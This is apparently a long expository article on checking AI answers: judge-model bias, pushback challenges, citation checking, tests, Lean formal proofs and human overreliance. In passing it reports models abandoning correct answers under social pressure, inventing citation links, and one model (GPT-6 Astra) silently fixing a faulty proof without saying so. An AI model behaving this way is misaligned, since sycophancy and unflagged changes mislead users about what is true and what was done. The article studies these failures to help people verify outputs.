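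Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For two models that are each right on half of a set of four-option questions, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3, or about 33%. If they actually agree on 50%, their similarity is 0.17/0.67 = 0.25. (The full measure uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice.)

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version with an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

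Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for models from the judge's own family. The two results are compatible because Goel's measure compares models by their mistakes rather than by the company that made them, and the models judging proofs had detailed marking schemes. Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore help less than giving the reviewer criteria that don't depend on its own prior judgments.

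### Asking "Are you sure?"

The quickest way to get a model to review its own answer is to question it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Laban and co-authors in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models. That figure includes both wrong answers that were corrected and right answers that were abandoned, so it doesn't show whether the question did more harm than good.

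Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, separated the two. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The small model Qwen3-4B got 66% of a set of multiple-choice questions right. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. The corrections added 14.7 points to its score and the abandoned answers removed 9.0, for a net gain of 5.7 points. Challenging a model helps only when its initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Here that threshold is 76%. A model with higher initial accuracy would lose more right answers than it gained, unless it also abandoned a smaller share of them.

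Most of the gain came from giving the model room to reason. When Lee cut the replies off at 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and the gain disappeared. There may be little to reason through when a question only requires recalling a fact. For short factual answers, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made right answers wrong without correcting the wrong ones.

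Larger commercial models vary widely in how they respond to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave six of them arithmetic problems and then challenged their answers. Under most kinds of polite pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in at least 70% of its replies, and about nine in ten of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Haiku was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

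Written working can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. When challenged, Sonnet abandoned a wrong answer much less often if it came with a full derivation containing one planted error than if the wrong value was given alone. It is therefore better to ask for a fresh calculation than to ask whether the model is sure, and to give no weight to a changed answer that comes without new reasons.

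### False alarms and omissions

A reviewing model's objections about mathematics deserve less trust than its objections about general issues. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on astrophysics and machine learning papers with no planted errors, and a panel judged the objections. The panel found 3% of the general objections clearly false, compared with 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Single models with no special instructions had the lowest rates of clearly false objections, but they raised almost no mathematical ones.

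A second review can filter out faults that the first reviewer invented. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to review proofs, together with a further check on whether the problems it reports are real.

Reviewers have more trouble noticing missing information than incorrect information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A user can partly make up for this by giving the reviewer a list of what a complete answer should contain. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined reviews may also have contained many of them.

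### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers also use judge models to measure how often another model is right, but trusting the judge's scores directly can give the wrong ranking. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and it marks other models' answers by whether they match its own. Model A gets those 80 questions and 10 others right, while model B gets those 80 and 15 others right. The judge marks the 10 and 15 extra correct answers as wrong, so it scores A at 90 and B at 85, although A actually got 90 right and B got 95.

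The usual remedy is to have people label a small random sample and use it to correct the judge's average over a much larger set. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then even with unlimited verdicts from the judge,

value of each human label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

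where 1 is the value of a label without a judge. They then showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Each label is then worth at most two, so a test that would need 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500.

A judge that passes every answer helps explain the limit. If the model is right 90% of the time, so is this judge, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are wrong. A judge can therefore have a high agreement rate and still be useless. The check in the first section, which passed 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, was correct on 86% of answers from a model that was right on 80%. That accuracy is higher than the theorem's condition allows, but ρ² is still 0.34, so the number of labels needed would fall only from 1,000 to about 660.

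In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that judges giving yes-or-no verdicts usually saved less than half, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The theorem allows larger savings when judging is much easier than answering, or when the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the model being judged. It also concerns average scores, so it doesn't limit how useful a reviewer can be at finding a particular error.

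### The best results so far

The strongest evidence for reviewer models comes from proofs and formal code. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorem statements into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and reviewed the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then searched the files and found mistakes in 11 of them that human review had missed. In seven more cases, they found that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers checked every finding before making changes.

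*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an AI check that flagged 29 errors in proofs by Claude Opus. Two experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the check had flagged a missing case that the statement didn't require. The AI then wrote new proofs for all 26, and none of the new proofs fell into the study's error category.

Repeated reviews of the same proof can also give a useful measure of confidence. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), human annotators accepted 91% of the proofs in which all eight AI reviews found no error. The acceptance rate was 68% when one review found an error and 22% when two to seven did.

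Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between human and model grading scales. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) accepted a proof only if three model judges passed it, and this matched the human verdict on 879 of 1,000 proofs. The judges passed 45 proofs that the human grader failed, but the human grader had given 32 of those a 4 or 5 out of 7, grades that the judges' scale did not include.

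### When a review counts as evidence

An objection counts as evidence if the user can confirm it independently. Otherwise, it only points to a part of the answer worth checking. The counterexample n = 9 disproves the claim about 24 no matter which model found it or what else that model got wrong.

A pass is harder to use, because there is nothing specific to confirm. It counts as evidence if someone has measured the reviewer's error rates on similar problems and on answers from a model of similar strength, so that the user knows roughly how much a pass raises the odds that the answer is right. Without such measurements, a pass should change little. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, treats every finding by the reviewer as a lead, and warns that failing to break a claim does not certify it.

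A list of possible errors can be useful even when most of the flags are wrong. *PremiseCheck* (2026) looked for factual errors in peer reviewers' comments, 4.8% of which contained one. Among the 5% of comments that its method rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common, so roughly one flag in seven to ten was right. Reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper found an error for 40% of the papers whose reviews contained one, compared with 29% when GPT-5.5 gave overall verdicts on the comments. If a flag takes five minutes to check and one in ten is right, finding an error takes about 50 minutes on average, which the user can weigh against the harm the error would do.

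## Checking against sources, calculations, tests and formal proofs

Two models can make the same error because they learned it from similar text. An official register, a calculator or a running program doesn't depend on what any model learned, so it can expose an error that every model makes. This is why running the code's tests helped Shu's panels so much on close decisions.

Suppose a user checks an AI's answer about a company's founding date against an official register, and that 98% of right answers and 1% of wrong answers match it. A wrong answer matches when the register has the same wrong date or the user misreads it. A match then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 98, which raises an 80% chance to 99.7%. In the earlier example of two models with shared errors, agreement multiplied the odds by only 2.5. The match rates for the register are invented, but a clerk's typing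 error and a model's false belief have different causes, so they will rarely produce the same wrong date.

The advantage disappears if the source isn't independent. A web page that someone wrote with a chatbot is more model output, and ten sites that copied the same press release count as one source.

### Tracing claims to their sources

To check a factual text, the user first splits it into claims that one piece of evidence could each confirm or refute. If a paragraph contains ten such claims, each has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, then the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

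The user then ranks the claims by how much harm they would do if false. A claim that other claims depend on belongs near the top. The user works down the list, opening the page cited for each claim to check whether it exists, supports the claim and is reliable.

A chatbot can do some of the work of preparing an answer for checking. Illingworth has it give the source's title, author, year and link for every factual statement in its answer, and quote the exact sentence that supports the statement. The chatbot must also say whether the source found only a correlation, and mark anything it can't source as unverified. The user still has to open the page, because the chatbot can invent the source or the quoted sentence.

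Take this invented paragraph, modelled on the false summary of Illingworth's paper:

> A 2019 paper by Illingworth and Jack describes poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. The workshops improved participants' memory by 27%. Councils should therefore use poetry to help residents remember climate advice.

| Claim, in order of importance | What the source shows |
|---|---|
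| The workshops improved memory by 27% | The figure isn't in the paper, which did not study memory |
| Councils should use poetry to help residents remember advice | This depends on the 27%, so it has no support |
| The workshops were with groups in Manchester and Bristol | Correct |
| The paper dates from 2019 | It came out in 2018 |

A search for the authors' names finds *Rhyme and reason*, a real paper in the journal *Climate Risk Management*. The figure "27%" doesn't appear in its text, and according to the methods section, the researchers analysed what participants wrote about environmental change. This qualitative study of two groups is a reasonable source on the participants' views, but it couldn't have established a percentage effect on memory. Someone who checked only the places would have found them correct and might have trusted the rest.

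When a page does discuss the claim, the user should check whether the AI's answer goes further than the page does. Illingworth cites a 2025 study of 4,900 summaries by ten models, in which most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts they summarised. On 100 medical articles, AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as expert summaries to contain broad generalisations. A summary can turn a result about men over 60 into a result about adults, or a limitation that the researchers raised into a finding.

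To judge whether a figure is reliable, the user should trace it back to whoever first measured it. If a news article quotes a charity that quotes a survey, the user should read the survey itself, including its date and how its respondents were chosen.

Citations don't show everything a model drew on. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the pages that searches returned with the pages the answers cited. ChatGPT cited about 13% of the returned pages, Claude 20% and Grok 2%. A claim without a citation may come from an uncited page or from the model's memory, and the user can't tell which.

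### How often citations support the claim

Some links lead nowhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten AI systems gave in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% didn't work. For 3% to 13%, the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy either, so these pages probably never existed. (The archive is incomplete, so a few may have been real.)

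Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that search once. Most of the difference came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented only 3.5%. In a separate set of questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% of its links on mathematics.

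Software can fix most dead links in AI citations. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and looks for archived copies, and told them to correct their own citations. The share of links confirmed dead fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits.

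A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and this is much more common. For Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, 14 models wrote reports with web access on questions drawn from a set of 130. A program paired each claim with its citation and fetched the page, and an AI judge decided whether the page supported the claim. These are seven of the models:

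| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A glance at the page would therefore wrongly reassure readers far too often. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. All of them now have successors, whose citations would need their own test.

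The last column is best read as a rough estimate of how often a reader who opened the cited page would find the claim there, not as the share of claims that were true. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so one citation might have to support several sentences that the model never meant it to cover. The judge was itself a model, which the researchers had calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions.

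Citations became less reliable when Onweller and colleagues let models make more tool calls, such as searches. As the maximum rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the topic. They suggest that a model with too much material mixes up which fact came from which page. They tested only two models this way, but someone who needs reliable citations may do better to ask several narrow questions than to request one long report.

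Automatic claim-checkers judge whether a source supports a claim. Onweller and colleagues summarise earlier tests of these tools. In a 2024 benchmark, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored 80% on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. If it made both mistakes equally often, passing its check would multiply by about 4 the odds that a citation is good. Finding the right source is harder than judging a given one. In another 2024 test, models identified the paper that a passage was citing only 4% to 18% of the time, and a 2025 system that retrieved papers to check its choices reached 68%. Today's models probably do better. But in a 2025 comparison across 14 benchmarks, ambiguous human labels changed which checkers scored highest, so a better model won't settle every case. For now, these tools are most useful for choosing which citations to open first.

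### Recalculating a numerical answer

The best way to check a number is often to recalculate it from the original data. As the finance tests suggested, a model that misreads a table may make the same mistake each time. Redoing the arithmetic with the model's inputs would repeat that mistake, so the user should copy the inputs from the table again and use a calculator or spreadsheet for the arithmetic.

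A quick check of the units can show that a formula is wrong. Suppose a model writes that a ball dropped from a height h lands after 2h/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Metres divided by metres per second squared gives seconds squared, but a time has to be in seconds. The correct formula is √(2h/g). This check can't catch a wrong numerical factor, though, so √(3h/g) would pass.

Limiting cases, where one quantity is zero or very large, can give bounds on an answer. Suppose a model calculates the monthly payment on a $240,000 loan over 20 years at 3% annual interest. With no interest, the payment would be $240,000 / 240 = $1,000, so the real payment must be higher. Interest starts at $600 a month and falls as the debt shrinks, so the payment must be below $1,600. These bounds rule out an answer of $931 but not a wrong answer of $1,400.

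Substituting the answer back into the problem is a stronger test. A spreadsheet can do this by starting with $240,000, adding 0.25% interest each month and subtracting the payment. With a payment of $1,331.03, the balance reaches zero after 240 months, apart from rounding. With a payment of $1,400, the borrower would have overpaid by about $22,600 by then.

Substituting numbers is also a way to check algebra, if the user chooses them well. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of a faulty proof that factorises x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Both expressions equal 0 at x = 1 and x = −1, so testing only those values would miss the mistake. At x = 0, the original expression equals 1 but the factorised one equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Two cubic expressions that agree at four different values of x are identical,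 so four matches would prove a factorisation like this correct.

Substituting a solution back into an equation doesn't show that it is the only one. If a model solves x² = 9 and gives only x = 3, the answer passes the check even though −3 is missing.

Scientists check new formulas by testing them against laws that any correct formula must obey. A discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) quotes a physics paper about a formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured and another OpenAI model then proved. The physicists checked the result by hand using a standard recursion, a method that builds complicated cases from simpler ones. They also confirmed that it satisfied several known identities, none of which was obvious from the formula. A formula that only looked plausible would probably have failed at least one of them.

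### What a passing test shows

Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 but fails for 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The three passes show that the function works for those three years and give only weak evidence about any others.

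Testing every possible input is rarely practical. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. Random testing gives a statistical guarantee instead. If 300 random inputs all pass, the failure rate on inputs of that kind is probably below 1%. The leap-year function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so testing 300 random years would miss the fault about 10% of the time, while a single test of the year 2100 would find it.

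It is therefore better to choose tests from the requirements than from the code. They should include boundary cases, empty and invalid inputs, and anything that worked before the change. A model that writes both the code and the tests may build the same misunderstanding into both, so the user should work out some of the expected results independently. Another useful trick is to break the program on purpose. If the tests still pass, they don't cover the part that the user broke. (How programmers treat a passing test in practice is a matter for the next section.)

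Software that many people have used for years can still have faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, relies on a small program called the kernel to check each step and reject invalid proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unproven claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Another part of Lean normally catches the bad input first, so the fault appeared only when someone sent a definition straight to the kernel.

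The false proof also passed a second checker, nanoda, because the version used had a different bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

For some programs, a proof can cover the inputs that tests leave out. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean, ran its test suite successfully, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a similar process for cryptographic code already in use, in which software translates the code into Lean, AI systems write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them. Asterisk magazine reports that Amazon Web Services uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its policy system for controlling access.

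A formal proof of code shows that the code meets its specification, the formal description of what it should do. If the specification for the calendar function said that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, someone could prove that the faulty function meets that specification.

### What Lean checks

A theorem usually covers infinitely many cases, so no number of examples can prove it. In Lean, a person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as code, and the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, earlier results and axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. A persuasive style makes no difference because the check doesn't depend on how plausible a step looks.

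Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to interpret a claim that Lean has checked a proof in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post sets out four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the accepted axioms?
4. Does a second, independent kernel accept it?

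Software can answer the last three questions. The question about axioms matters because an author could add the theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. The tool Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation on Reservoir, the user supplies one file with the theorem as it should read, another with the proposed proof, and a list of permitted axioms.

The Collatz bug shows why a second kernel is worth running. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and a compiler bug could still cause a mistake. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche to help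 check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November 2026. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Matching the formal statement to the theorem still takes mathematical judgement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right at first glance:

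```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem might state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ doesn't equal cⁿ. This statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because Lean only checks that it is meaningful. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that the formal theorem Anthropic proved adds the conditions 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c.

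A mistake that makes the Lean version of a theorem false would soon come to light, because a false statement has no valid proof. An error that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a theorem about sequences of random steps. The Lean version required each step to be known in advance and to have an average of zero, given what was already known. Only a step that is always zero meets both conditions, so the theorem covered almost nothing of interest. Its proof was valid, and the author later corrected the condition.

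Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers can find such mismatches. They collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, 110 of which did not match their source. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, judging 82.7% of the statements correctly. Its published scores imply that it missed 18 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 faithful statements. A pass from it therefore multiplies the odds that a statement is faithful by about 5, which is useful but far from the certainty people associate with Lean. GPT-6 Astra supplied most of the labels, with a person deciding the uncertain cases, so some labels may be wrong. The researchers sought out statements with suspected problems, so the share of mismatches doesn't show how common they are.

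Lean code sometimes omits the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it had, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's smaller audit of its own 26 Lean files, using Buzzard's four questions. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

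A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the faulty factorisation and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It corrected the mistake without saying so and produced a valid proof, which could have misled someone into trusting the original.

Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One step in OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. But a reader who wants to reuse that step can't rely on the Lean code to verify the paper's version.

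### How far formal proof now reaches

Formalising a proof used to take so long that few mathematicians tried it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a rule of thumb of 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook, and guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, formalising OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken 132,800 person-hours, but OpenAI did it in 17 hours.

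In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

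This proof does well on all the questions a reader might ask about it. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and its statement of the theorem matches the one in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, which human experts check carefully. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code independently. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided temporary access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Asher compared the proof with the literature and found no mathematical errors, though some intermediate results cover only the special cases the proof needs.

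On 26 October, Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

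The work exposed many small errors in the published articles and 34 more serious problems, the largest in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that the formal proof takes another route.

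The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, where anyone who knows a little Lean can read the conditions on a, b, c and n. The classification depends on definitions of all the groups on the list, including sporadic groups that are mostly missing from Mathlib. Buzzard puts the essential definitions at about 5,600 lines, and had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic ones carefully. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it.

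Lean's acceptance of a proof is good evidence against some errors in the definitions but weak evidence against others. Suppose a theorem says that every group of a certain kind is on a list. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. If it let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof. Finding this kind of error requires reading the definitions or testing them against known facts, such as the number of elements in each group.

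### Getting a verified fact to a whole group of models

A verified fact can correct a group of models that agree on a falsehood, but only if it reaches them in a way they can't outvote. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) studied this with a shared record of 16 copies of one fact, such as whether a warehouse had dispatched an order. At the start, 14 were wrong. At each ordinary update, a model read three copies chosen at random and wrote its conclusion over another. It had no access to the true value, only to the copies it read.

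The model GPT-4.1 mini nearly always followed the majority. In a preliminary test, when two of the three reports were wrong, it gave the wrong answer 95 times out of 96. Correcting a single copy therefore achieves little. If 13 of the 16 copies are still wrong and x is the share that are wrong, the chance that at least two of three random reports are wrong is

3x² − 2x³ = 3(13/16)² − 2(13/16)³ ≈ 91%

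so the next update will probably write the false value again.

In the main experiment, 12 of the 128 updates wrote the true value directly to a random copy. When these corrections all came at the start, 11 of 18 runs with GPT-4.1 mini ended with every copy right and 6 with every copy wrong. When they were spread out evenly, 3 runs ended with every copy right, and on average 60% of the copies were wrong at the end. Early corrections seemed to work better, but the difference was within the margin of error. With the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, spreading them out gave slightly better average results than putting them first, but that difference was also within the margin of error.

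For a group of 16 copies that strictly follows the majority, Gupta calculated that 9 random corrections would give about a 52% chance of eventually reaching the right consensus. A 95% chance would take 23 random corrections, because they often land on a copy that is already right. Checking each copy once would take 16 corrections and fix every error.

Reading the true value once and writing it to all 16 copies is simpler still. Gupta didn't test this because it removes the error by design. With several chatbots or agents, the equivalent is to put the verified fact and its source into every conversation and shared note, instead of correcting one model and hoping the correction spreads to the others.

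## What human checkers catch and miss

Even with good tools, a person usually decides what to check and whether to accept the answer. People accept many wrong answers, often confidently. Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that one should have rejected. Automation bias is the broader tendency to trust an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence. Both are hard to measure, because someone who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that avoid this problem by counting how often people switch from their own first answer to the AI's.

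### Programmers checking an AI agent

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, test it, edit it or question the agent before submitting it. The code had to pass automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, meaning a mistake that the checks did not expose.

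Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking of their own, but much of it could not have exposed the mistake. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
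| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, an agent had to write code to total a member's charges, but its code did not subtract refunds. If a member pays $50 and gets $50 back, the balance should be zero, but this code would give $50. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the mistake. Testing a cancelled charge, which the task also covered, would not reveal it either.

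Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases where they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 2 of the other 31. The choice of test may not explain the whole difference, since understanding the task well makes it easier both to choose a good test and to repair the code.

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking about 0.9 points more thorough for the one they caught.

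Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

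The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task.

### When the AI knows more than the checker

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 420 people recruited online and the model GPT-5-mini on 1,886 items covering specialised knowledge, factual claims, long documents and attempts at deception. These items are often harder to check than code, which a programmer can run. On the main test set, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the most common human answer was right 49.9% of the time.

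People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Together, these figures imply that the model was right and people wrong on about 28%. When only one side was right, it was the model about three times in four. Someone in this position who overrides the AI at every disagreement will introduce more errors than they correct.

Always choosing correctly between the model's answer and the people's would have reached about 78%. Xu and colleagues tried to approach this by comparing the model's confidence with the people's, but their best rule reached only 69.3%. That is 0.4 points better than the model alone, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in their study.

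Participants also saw the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. Participants therefore improved mainly by adopting the model's right answers, with little sign that they got better at catching its wrong ones.

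### Professionals given wrong advice

Professionals also follow wrong advice, though people checking work in their own field should do better than Xu's participants, who were not experts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

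The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the scores average all six cases and the whole difference came from the three with flawed recommendations, these physicians scored about 28 points lower on those three.

The trial had no group working without AI, so this loss combines the harm done by bad advice with the absence of good advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) separated the two effects in experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people were right about 46% of the time on their own, 71% when an optional chatbot gave the right answer and 31% when it gave a wrong one. Wrong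 advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points compared with no advice.

In the first of these experiments, participants who opened the chat followed right advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time, so their acceptance was close to useless as a check. Even if they had followed all of the right advice, their acceptance would have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.25.

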